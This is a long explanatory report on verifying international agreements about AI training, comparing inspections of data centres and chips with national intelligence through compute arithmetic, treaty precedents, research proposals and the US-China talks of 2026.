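# Can inspections of AI training replace national intelligence about what developers are doing?

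## What inspectors and intelligence services can learn about AI training

In arms control and in proposals for controlling artificial intelligence, verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. A government can rely on inspectors, who examine sites, records and machines with the consent of the country they visit, or on its own intelligence services, which do not need consent. States have long used both for nuclear weapons, but no international body is known to inspect AI training.

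Suppose two countries have agreed that nobody will train an AI model above a certain size without a licence, and officials in country A suspect that a company in country B is doing so anyway. A's intelligence services may have noticed a big new building with heavy cooling equipment, a jump in local power use, or a careless message between engineers. They could tell little from most of this evidence about what the chips inside are computing. Inspectors with access to the building could get much closer to an answer by counting the chips, reading the logs and questioning the staff. But inspectors need someone to tell them where to look. If the training is happening in a building that B never reported, they will inspect the wrong place, and A's intelligence services are the most likely to know that.

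### What a training run leaves behind

A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model. The developer feeds in a very large amount of data, and software gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Developers run this work for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre (a building full of networked computers).

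The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on numbers with fractional parts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training the most powerful systems of that year took roughly 10^25 FLOP, and the largest runs have grown since.

Some rough arithmetic shows what 10^25 takes. The Nvidia H100 is a widely used AI chip, and analysts often express computing capacity in "H100-equivalents". One H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Suppose it manages 40% of that in practice. Then

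10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds,

or about 290,000 chip-days. Ten thousand H100s would finish in 29 days. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs 14 megawatts for that month. A run a hundred times larger, on 300,000 chips, would take about 97 days and 420 megawatts, which is the output of a fair-sized power station. The chips have to come from a factory, the electricity has to arrive by cable, and the heat has to go somewhere.

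An analyst can also reverse this arithmetic and estimate the FLOP done in a data centre from the energy it uses. On the assumptions above, each joule corresponds to a little under 3 × 10^11 operations. Each assumption introduces error, since newer chips do more operations per joule and outsiders rarely know how heavily an operator uses them. Wasil and colleagues think such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. A power reading alone also does not show whether a data centre is training a model or answering customers' questions.

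Algorithms leave almost no physical trail. A better training method might halve the FLOP needed for a given capability, and an engineer can carry it across a border from memory. Finished weights are also easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A state that copies somebody else's model skips the training run and, with it, nearly everything that satellites and chip counts could detect, although running the copy for many users would still take a lot of chips. Inspectors at a data centre would be unlikely to discover the theft, but an informant or an intercepted message might reveal it. Intelligence services are therefore better placed than inspectors to detect copied weights and secret methods, though the odds are probably poor for both.

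### Access, consent and two kinds of error

An inspection regime is a set of agreed rules that give outsiders access to sites, records, people or instruments so that they can check compliance. The inspectorate employs the inspectors and reports what they find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, is the obvious model, and proposals for AI inspections often borrow from it.

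National intelligence is information that a government gathers for itself without the other side's consent, through satellites, intercepts, informants and open sources. Arms control treaties use a narrower term, national technical means, for a state's own remote monitoring, mainly by satellite. A state does not need permission for this monitoring, but it sees more when the other side has agreed not to interfere or hide things. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could include a promise of non-interference like the one in the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow.

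A declared site is a facility that its owner or government has reported to the inspectorate. Routine inspections cover declared sites and follow a schedule or a quota. New START, the last of those nuclear treaties, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, at which inspectors did narrow tasks such as counting the warheads on a deployed missile. Under its predecessor, START I, monitors stayed at certain facilities continuously.

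Inspectors need a different tool to reach undeclared sites, which nobody has reported. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspect place, declared or not, usually at another party's request. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has the power to carry them out. The nuclear test-ban treaty, which has not entered into force, would let inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. A state that demands such a visit still needs a reason to suspect one place rather than another, and that reason is most likely to come from its own intelligence services.

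Inspectors and intelligence services can both miss real cheating or report cheating that did not happen (a false alarm). When cheating is rare, even a fairly accurate test can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose inspectors check 100 data centres, one of which is breaking the rules, with a test that catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest operators. They can expect 0.9 correct flags and about five wrong ones, so a flagged site is guilty only about 15% of the time. If a second source with the same error rates also flags the site, the probability of guilt rises to about 77%. This assumes that the two sources err independently. If the same tip prompted both the inspection and the second flag, or both sources relied on the same doctored log, the second flag adds much less evidence.

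### Ten methods, sorted by whose permission they need

In an early survey, Wasil and colleagues identified ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres, assuming an opponent who is actively hiding them. They sorted the methods by the cooperation each one requires and described a way to evade each.

| Cooperation needed | Method | What it could reveal | How a violator might beat it |
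|---|---|---|---|
| None from the suspected state | Satellite and aerial imagery | Cooling units, heat, movement of equipment | Build underground; pump heat into a large body of water |
| None from the suspected state | Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and projects that insiders know about | Secrecy rules; very small teams |
| None from the suspected state | Energy monitoring | Rough scale of the computing at a site | Mask the power use; build inside a power plant |
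| None from the suspected state | Customs data | Chip imports beyond what declared sites need | Make chips at home; use older ones |
| None from the suspected state | Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Shell companies |
| Access | Data centre inspections | Chip numbers, activity logs, tampering | Hide hardware; doctor the logs |
| Access | Chip factory inspections | Number and type of chips produced | Conceal production lines |
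| Access | AI developer inspections | Code, safety tests, staff concerns | Conceal code; move the work to an unregistered organisation |
| Rules for chip makers | Chip location tracking | Where each chip is | Alter the chip; fake its location |
| Rules for chip makers | Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses, such as linking too many chips | Alter the chip's built-in software; spread the training out |

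Wasil and colleagues label the first five "national technical means", but most of them are simply national intelligence. The label stretches the treaty phrase a long way, because informants and bank reports are not technical means.

The groups also depend on one another more than a table can show. A determined government can stop potential whistleblowers among its engineers from contacting foreigners. Wasil and colleagues propose regular face-to-face interviews with staff as a remedy, which are a form of inspection. They add that to catch a forbidden run, data centre inspectors would probably need chips that keep logs of their own activity. Without such chips, an inspector can count the machines and still not know what they computed last month. The many advanced chips already in use were not built to keep these logs, so a regime would have to retrofit them or wait for them to wear out.

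Chip-based reporting is the least tried of the ten methods. Wasil and colleagues cite as its closest precedent a line of Nvidia graphics cards that could detect when their owners were using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The precedent is weak because those cards slowed the mining but didn't report it to anyone, and by 2022 mining software could bypass the limit.

Customs data has become less useful since 2024, at least for tracking China's chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese firms were placing few orders for Nvidia's H200 chip because China is trying to build its own, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Chips made domestically don't appear in import records. Factory inspections would fill that gap, and inspectors would have few companies to cover because few can make advanced chips. The newest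 kinds require lithography machines built by ASML, a Dutch firm. Inspectors could count those machines to work out the maximum number of chips a plant can make, but only if the factory owner's government lets them in.

The methods are meant to cover each other's gaps, and it seems they would to some extent. But the 2024 list came from a literature review and informal interviews, and it includes no estimate of how often any method would succeed against a competent opponent. Wasil and colleagues themselves call for exercises in which one team tries to hide a data centre and another tries to find it.

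### What "substitute" can mean

People who argue about whether inspection can substitute for intelligence often have different things in mind.

Inspections could fully replace national intelligence only if they gave a government everything it needs to know about foreign AI programmes. Inspectors would need a complete list of sites, and they cannot confirm that a list is complete from the inspected party's declaration alone. Counting chips might solve this problem. If inspectors knew how many advanced chips every factory had made and tried to locate each one, the chips in a hidden data centre would be missing from their count. This would require the consent of every chip-making country and a way to account for chips already sold.

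Inspections may reduce reliance on national intelligence without replacing it. Inspectors cover the known sites, and the intelligence services concentrate on the rest. Suppose factory and customs records suggest that a country holds 500,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors have counted 460,000 at declared sites. The services then have to look for only 40,000 chips. That search still matters because, on the arithmetic above, 40,000 chips could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about a week. It is also possible that no hidden site exists and the records are off by 8%.

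Inspectors can also check claims based on intelligence. If a government announces that its satellites or informants have found a forbidden training run at a particular place, inspectors can go and look. This does not reduce intelligence work, which supplies the claims to be checked. It mostly benefits third parties, since a country that would not take Washington's or Beijing's word might take the inspectorate's. Inspectors can use satellite images too, as the IAEA does to check what states have told it and to plan its visits.

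An argument can hold under one of these readings and fail under another. For example, a workload check tests whether chips are running the computation their operator reported. A good one would greatly reduce reliance on intelligence at known sites but do very little to replace the search for unknown ones.

### What exists in late 2026

Present arrangements are limited under any of these readings. Two of them, the US-China talks and the European Commission's powers over AI models, let one government learn something about AI work in another's territory, but neither gives anyone a right to enter a foreign data centre.

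American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism in September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House described the dialogue as a place to exchange views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The White House also does not want the talks to grow into much more. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree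 a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

A notice sent through the planned US-China AI incident channel would contain only what the reporting government chose to disclose after something had gone wrong. That government would also have to know about the incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

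One item on the reported Chinese agenda does come close to verification. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists what the next round of talks should settle: which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. Penalizing a failure to report makes sense only if the other side can find out that there was something to report. Without inspectors, it would have to rely on intelligence for that.

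The next round was due in November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th and promised more cooperation on AI, but made no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Both sides confirmed a separate date for the dialogue, 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Whether that meeting took place, and what came of it, remains unconfirmed.

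Access can go deeper within a single country. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, have pledged to let evaluators from other organisations work inside their companies. These evaluators enter at the company's invitation, and a foreign government would learn from them only what somebody decides to publish or pass on. Illinois's audits of developers, which start in 2028, give foreign governments no direct access.

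Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about general-purpose models, those able to do many different tasks, and can evaluate the models itself. This applies to any developer that offers such a model on the European market, even if the model was built in California or Hangzhou. But the Commission can learn little about a model that a developer trains in secret and never offers in Europe, and the officials in country A were worried about a secret training run.

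## Three views on whether inspection can replace intelligence

Nobody appears to argue for replacing national intelligence entirely with inspections. The researchers who trust inspectors most still want intelligence services to look for undeclared sites, and the best-known scheme that relies on spying also includes inspections. They disagree about which source to rely on most. One camp would build an agreement around access to chips and data centres. Another relies mainly on what a state can find out without asking permission. A third wants several separate checks at once, including national intelligence, so that a violator who beats one still has to beat the others.

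### Inspection first

The case for inspection starts with the fact that satellites and power readings reveal little about what chips are computing. For this reason, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that remote monitoring alone cannot verify an agreement that regulates AI training.

Earlier arms agreements were easier to monitor than an agreement on AI training would be. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors because governments did not think anyone could hide a fleet under construction. The United States and the Soviet Union relied only on their own intelligence to check their nuclear agreements until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of missiles. Analysts could largely judge compliance by counting battleships or missile silos, but counting data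 centres would show them little of what developers are doing inside.

Spies and hackers can discover more than satellites can. Harack and colleagues accept this, but they doubt that such access would be reliable, since the target can improve its security at any time. They also doubt that it would be mutual. Both sides need to see enough to be satisfied, and hacking by one side does not reassure the other. A government may also keep quiet about a violation to protect the source that revealed it.

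*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips instead of relying on detecting secret data centres. Chips come from a narrow supply chain, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones. Many small data centres can also work together on a single training run, so knowing who has the chips matters more than finding large data centres. The parties would first establish where the chips are, either at the factory or through declarations that inspectors check. Inspectors would then count the chips on site and install cameras to make sure they stay there.

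Scher and Thiergart think that physical inspections of this kind could start immediately if governments allowed them. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive, but an opponent who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, and existing chips probably need better protection against tampering. They write that access can often substitute for technology, meaning that inspectors can do the work of devices that aren't ready yet. They don't claim that inspections can replace spies, and they would still monitor data centres as well as chips.

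Their inspectors would have many sites to visit. If an agreement banned large training runs, a violator would probably spread the work over sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. One such site, equipped with H100s, would need about 58 days for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Twenty of them could finish in about three days if spreading the work didn't reduce efficiency. It does, but nobody knows how small the loss will be in a few years, and Harack and colleagues plan for the case where it is small.

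Millions of AI chips are already in use, and Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to inspect them all frequently and in detail. They propose that inspectors examine a whole data centre once, return to parts of it after maintenance or a challenge, and make random visits where a test requires someone on site.

Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic that governments would let inspectors in. An inspector walking through a data centre using only their eyes and ears would learn its layout, what hardware it holds and how the machines connect, which is what they came to check. Inspectors under the INF Treaty worked in much more sensitive places. Armed forces might still object to showing a rival where their chips are.

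Such a visit would not reveal what the servers are computing, so Harack and colleagues would add hardware that records what the chips do, and a neutral data centre where computers could check the records without revealing either side's secrets to the other. This regime would do the most to reduce reliance on intelligence, but it does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

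Inspection also has a political attraction because other countries may believe the result. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in their blog post *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (June 2026), looked at how past treaties had handled this. They analysed a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 during a two-day research sprint in April 2026. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and an institution supplied the inspectors 4.9% of the time. In multilateral treaties, an institution supplied them 47.4% of the time. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras that run continuously, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties.

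Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difficulty of organising hundreds of mutual inspections, and add that a state cannot so easily dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. This seems plausible, but the figures describe what negotiators wrote into treaties, not whether institutional inspectors caught more cheating. Some of the percentages must also represent very few mechanisms. The whole database contains 99, so 4.9% of the bilateral ones can be no more than four.

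Past practice also gives little reason to expect a neutral AI inspectorate soon. The United States and China are talking to each other, and pairs of countries have nearly always inspected each other rather than using a neutral body. For thirteen years, about thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. An American team at a Chinese data centre might be just as diligent, but a third country would still have to trust the American account of what it found.

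Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation for a treaty with many members. It would spend most of its effort on continuous monitoring, gathering power-grid data, chip export data, patterns in cloud computing use, and readings that operators volunteer. Inspectors would back this up with on-site visits, routinely at the largest facilities and at others when the data looked unusual or a member state asked.

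A challenge inspection normally begins when one state accuses another, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have held back when the suspect was backed by a great power. They propose that an anomaly in the computing data trigger the inspection automatically, without an accuser. This would avoid a diplomatic quarrel, but the trigger can respond only to data that reaches the monitoring network, and much of that data would come from the country under suspicion. A hidden data centre with its own gas turbines and domestically made chips might produce no anomaly. A sensitive trigger would also send inspectors to many data centres that had broken no rules, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration to later work.

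They don't expect the network to be enough on its own, either. The database contains ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means and seven that prohibit concealment, all in bilateral treaties. A multilateral AI treaty with such clauses would be new, and they think it would help.

Staffing may also be a serious problem. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Its inspectors, like those of the chemical weapons organisation, earn $80,000 to $130,000, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of senior engineers at leading AI developers at $500,000 to $3 million. With that pay gap, an AI inspectorate would lose people it had trained to the companies it inspects.

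### Intelligence first

Inspectors need the host government's permission, and the government can refuse a visit, delay it until the evidence is gone, or show them only the halls where nothing is wrong. A refusal is weak evidence of a violation, because governments also refuse for other reasons. Harack and colleagues mention that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors because he was concerned that they would expose the security apparatus that protected him.

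Interviews with staff have the same weakness. A violator can keep inspectors away from employees who saw the violation, or assign the prohibited work only to people it trusts. Spying doesn't need the host's cooperation, and the host may not know which of its secrets spies have learned.

A week before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the L.A. Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* reported that top US officials doubted whether anyone could credibly enforce or verify an AI agreement. The public evidence of these doubts is thin, because the newspaper did not name the officials or give their reasons. It also did not report that they would rather rely on intelligence. Some of them may simply not want an agreement. The article described a team divided over whether to negotiate with China at all, under a president who had just rejected calls to slow AI development.

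Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, give an argument for doubt in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, which trained experts can repeat and compare with an objective standard. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors used a neutron detector to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable way to detect the harm an AI system might do before it happens, and they conclude that arms control is not ready for military AI.

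Their objection applies much more strongly to rules about what a model can do than to rules about how much computing went into it, because chips and electricity are as physical as neutrons. The objection doesn't favour intelligence services either, because a spy who steals a model's weights faces the same problem of working out what the model might do.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for relying on intelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect a voluntary halt to AI development to fail because each side would fear that the other was working in secret. No verification mechanisms exist to calm that fear, so both sides would carry on.

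Their alternative is a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that sought dominance through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it was complete. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in roughly this position, and they like that reaching it requires no long treaty negotiation.

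This kind of deterrence requires a government to discover a rival's project, judge how dangerous it has become, and learn enough about it to know what to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments can do this fairly easily through espionage. They argue that one undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program, would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies, and that a giant government compound in the desert would be easy to see by satellite.

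Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, replied that MAIM depends on states observing one another's progress towards superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks), and that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Their own text partly supports him. In one table, they class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a "tame" technical problem, meaning one with clear boundaries, but surveilling rival AI projects as a "wicked" one, meaning it is open-ended and each attempted solution tends to produce new difficulties.

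Spying on developers may also get harder with time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that large, state-backed AI projects will have much better security than today's companies, which could make covert sabotage less and less feasible. That argument is about sabotage, but hackers have to get past many of the same defences to read a developer's messages. If the defences held, rivals could lose access to information about a project at about the time it became most alarming. Better computer security would not end espionage, though, because informants might still pass on information.

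Poor information is especially dangerous under MAIM because states act on what they believe. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state should expect sabotage if any rival thinks its project poses an unacceptable risk. An intelligence service could start a conflict by mistaking a shopping app's servers for a secret training run.

This is why Hendrycks and colleagues also want inspections. The threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand access, which would help them spare data centres that only serve consumers. They compare inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other's unarmed aircraft fly overhead to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. They also suggest that AI systems could do the inspecting, by examining code on site and reporting only whether the facility complies, though they call this speculative.

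Both camps would therefore use inspections and intelligence, but they disagree about which should come first. Harack and colleagues would rely mainly on inspectors and their instruments, and use intelligence to check for sites missing from the declarations. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely mainly on spies, with inspections to check whether a suspicion is justified before anyone acts on it.

### Both together

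Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, ask what a government would have to confirm before it could trust another's compliance. Their working paper, most of whose contributors come from the American research institute RAND, covers work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Developers would first declare what they had done. Somebody would then have to confirm that:

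- the models and their outputs came about in the way the developer declared;
- they have the properties that the rules require, such as a safe result on a particular test;
- the declared work accounts for all the computing at known data centres;
- nobody has a hidden data centre, or a scattered collection of chips, that is large enough for a violation.

A violator will try to evade whichever of these four checks is weakest. If a regime would detect 95% of the cheating covered by each of the first three checks but only 30% of hidden data centres, its detection rate against a violator who knows this is about 30%. Improving the first three checks will not raise that rate.

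Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of methods that covers all four points, so one complete layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected traces of what they did, for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; the other side may distrust the chip's supplier; insecure chips may need replacing |
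| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Instruments such as power meters estimate the total computing, and trusted computers re-run parts of the declared work | Limited precision; no complete defence yet against code and data that fake a result |
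| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence, with regular personal contact and perhaps a reward | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Officials question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Services use agents, intercepts and hacking | Adversarial; third parties cannot easily check it; effectiveness unclear |

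National intelligence is on the list because it can bear on all four points and may work without the inspected country's cooperation. Baker and colleagues see good reasons to leave intelligence gathering to states. Governments have spent decades building their intelligence services, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. States already face spying by each other, and authorising an international agency to spy would expose its members to a new danger.

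Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on countries with stronger ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States and China had an agreement, a third country might trust each of them to police the other out of self-interest. This would work less well if both powers found it convenient to overlook the same kind of violation.

Baker and colleagues put two familiar arms control tools, satellite images and visits to suspect sites, among 15 supplementary methods rather than on the list of six, because a state could hide a data centre underwater or spread its training over many small sites. The supplementary methods can still help indirectly, because a state that hires one of the few companies that know how to build an underwater data centre increases the number of people who might reveal it.

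However, Baker and colleagues set a fairly low standard for a full layer. A method qualified if they could outline a plausible defence against every way of evading it that they had identified. They worked from published research and 18 expert interviews, without field trials. National intelligence met the standard, although they call its effectiveness unclear.

The main attraction of six layers is redundancy. If, for illustration, each caught half of all violations and they failed independently, together they would catch 98%. But a violator who entrusts a secret project to a small group of loyal, closely watched people weakens whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence at once. If those three layers always failed together, they would catch only half of violations, instead of the 87.5% they would catch if they failed independently.

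Large AI projects have so far needed too many people to be easy to keep secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably leave out builders and maintenance staff. But Baker and colleagues warn that AI systems may take over much of the work. The L.A. Times reported in September 2026 that leading American developers had begun to use their most advanced models to train the next generation. A project that needs 20 engineers instead of 500 has far fewer people who might talk to an inspector or a foreign agent.

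The layers that depend on people are also the only ones a government could set up soon. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the other three until research makes substantial progress. Somebody would have to design dedicated security hardware for chips, test it thoroughly and persuade manufacturers to adopt it. Network taps would require finding or building suitable devices and working out how to prove from the intercepted traffic that a group of chips ran only the declared work. Sensors still need, among other things, tamper-proof enclosures and better estimates of how much power a given workload should draw.

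Another obstacle is that precise checks might require millions of devices, with a sensor or tap for every AI chip. Nvidia alone was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Research funding was small. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of security devices, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related work. Most of the problems they listed were getting little or no attention in early 2025.

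They want to start with pilot projects, then have top-class attackers, perhaps including intelligence agencies, try to defeat what those projects produce, and begin mass production only after that. Until then, a government that adopted the combined approach would rely on whistleblowers, interviews and its own spies. In the short run, the combined view is therefore closer to the intelligence-first view than its list of six layers suggests.

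### Where the views part

The three views rest on different expectations about matters of fact, and hardly anyone has tested them on AI.

1. How often would a state find a data centre that nobody had declared? Scher and Thiergart expect chip tracking to be more reliable than a search for buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to expose any project large enough to threaten a rival.
2. Can anyone establish what the chips in a known data centre are computing? If the instruments that Harack and colleagues propose don't work, inspectors will mostly be counting machines.
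3. Will intelligence services tell inspectors enough to be useful? An inspectorate whose staff come from rival states is an uncomfortable place to leave a secret.
4. When inspectors find nothing and an intelligence service insists that something is there, which of them is more often right? Third countries have good reason to believe a neutral inspectorate only if its record is better than the services'.
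5. How long can a government wait for an answer? In nuclear verification, the time a state would need to build a bomb affects how often inspectors have to visit. A hidden training run might take only a week, which is not long to negotiate access.
6. Can inspectors keep up with the people they inspect? Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months. A violator would have all of that time to study how the inspectors operate.

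## Finding data centres that nobody declared

No international body inspects data centres, so nobody has tried to hide one from international inspectors. But nuclear inspectors have been looking for hidden facilities since the 1990s, and their record gives some idea of how much AI inspectors would find without help from intelligence services.

### What nuclear inspectors missed

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year. They accounted for the uranium that Iraq had declared and reported nothing wrong. Iraq was meanwhile working on equipment to enrich uranium for a bomb, some of it in other buildings on the same site. Under the rules of the time, inspectors focused on declared material and had little practical means of looking anywhere else. They uncovered the programme only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council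 had given them the right to go almost anywhere.

Foreign intelligence services had not done much better. The United States suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb, but when the war began it had identified only a few of the programme's sites. Iraq's main enrichment method used giant magnets, and few analysts expected anyone to revive it because American engineers had given it up as wasteful after the Second World War. Iraq is therefore good evidence that inspectors who see only declared sites can miss a large secret programme, but it gives little reason to expect that intelligence services will find one.

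In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which a state must also declare uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may pick up particles of enriched uranium.

Iran had not accepted the Protocol in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that the country was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. The source of the group's information is still disputed, and some suspect a foreign intelligence service. IAEA inspectors first saw the enrichment plant there in February 2003. Iran then applied the Protocol voluntarily, but stopped in early 2006.

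In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Their intelligence services had been watching it for some time. Iran had written to the IAEA about the plant a few days before the announcement, probably because it realised the plant had been discovered. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, against roughly 50,000 planned at Natanz, so there was much less to find. Routine inspections exposed neither plant, but the Protocol was not in use in Iran when either came to light, so the two cases are weak evidence of how well it works.

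*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study by the six-layer working paper's lead author, covers agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure and detected the few known serious attempts at cheating. The IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, but all the weapons programmes behind those facilities were discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb.

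This is a good record, but it covers only known violations, so it leaves out any that nobody discovered. The number of attempts is also very small. If there were three, a system that catches only half of all violations would still have a one in eight chance of catching all three.

Inspectors also didn't achieve this record alone. Baker writes that the IAEA looks for undeclared facilities by taking voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, analysing its own more limited information, and then investigating places that look suspicious. Nobody can tell from the results how well inspectors would have done without the tips.

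Under a nuclear test ban, an international body can do more of the searching itself. A network of 300 sensor stations monitors the ground, air and sea for the waves an explosion sends out, and samples the air for the particles it releases, so that analysts can work out where it happened. A data centre gives off no similar signal that a distant station could detect, and computing leaves no particles for an inspector to swab. Anyone searching from outside has to look mainly for the building, its electricity and its heat.

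### How small a site can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, asked in *How to Catch a GPU* at what size each method of finding a data centre stops working. They conclude that sites above about 10 megawatts are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They equate 10 megawatts with 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one kilowatt per chip, a little less than the 1.4 kilowatts used in the earlier arithmetic.

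A large undeclared data centre is recognisable from above mostly because of its cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site needs large chillers or cooling towers, which are economical only above roughly 5 to 10 megawatts, but its computers would fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building would look unusual.

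At a tenth of that size, a site can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 H100-equivalents, everything fits into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units of the kind that 43% of American commercial buildings have. Aerial photographs would show these units more sharply, but that would not help much because so many other buildings have them.

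A site's power draw also depends on which chips it uses. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis has 1.11 million H100-equivalents and draws 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts for a site in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's own chips. At these ratios, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 8.5 megawatts with the Memphis hardware and 21 with Huawei's. Chinese chips may not appear in import records, but for now their higher power use makes a data centre easier to detect.

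The 10-megawatt figure rests on very little evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten took it from one open study, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer tested software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed the only four smaller ones in the sample, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. The real limit could therefore lie anywhere between 3.2 megawatts and the size of the smallest site it found. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites above 10 megawatts the sample included. They do acknowledge that the figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

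Some large data centres also break the rule even though nobody is trying to hide them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, although one such building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely and give off more heat per square metre.

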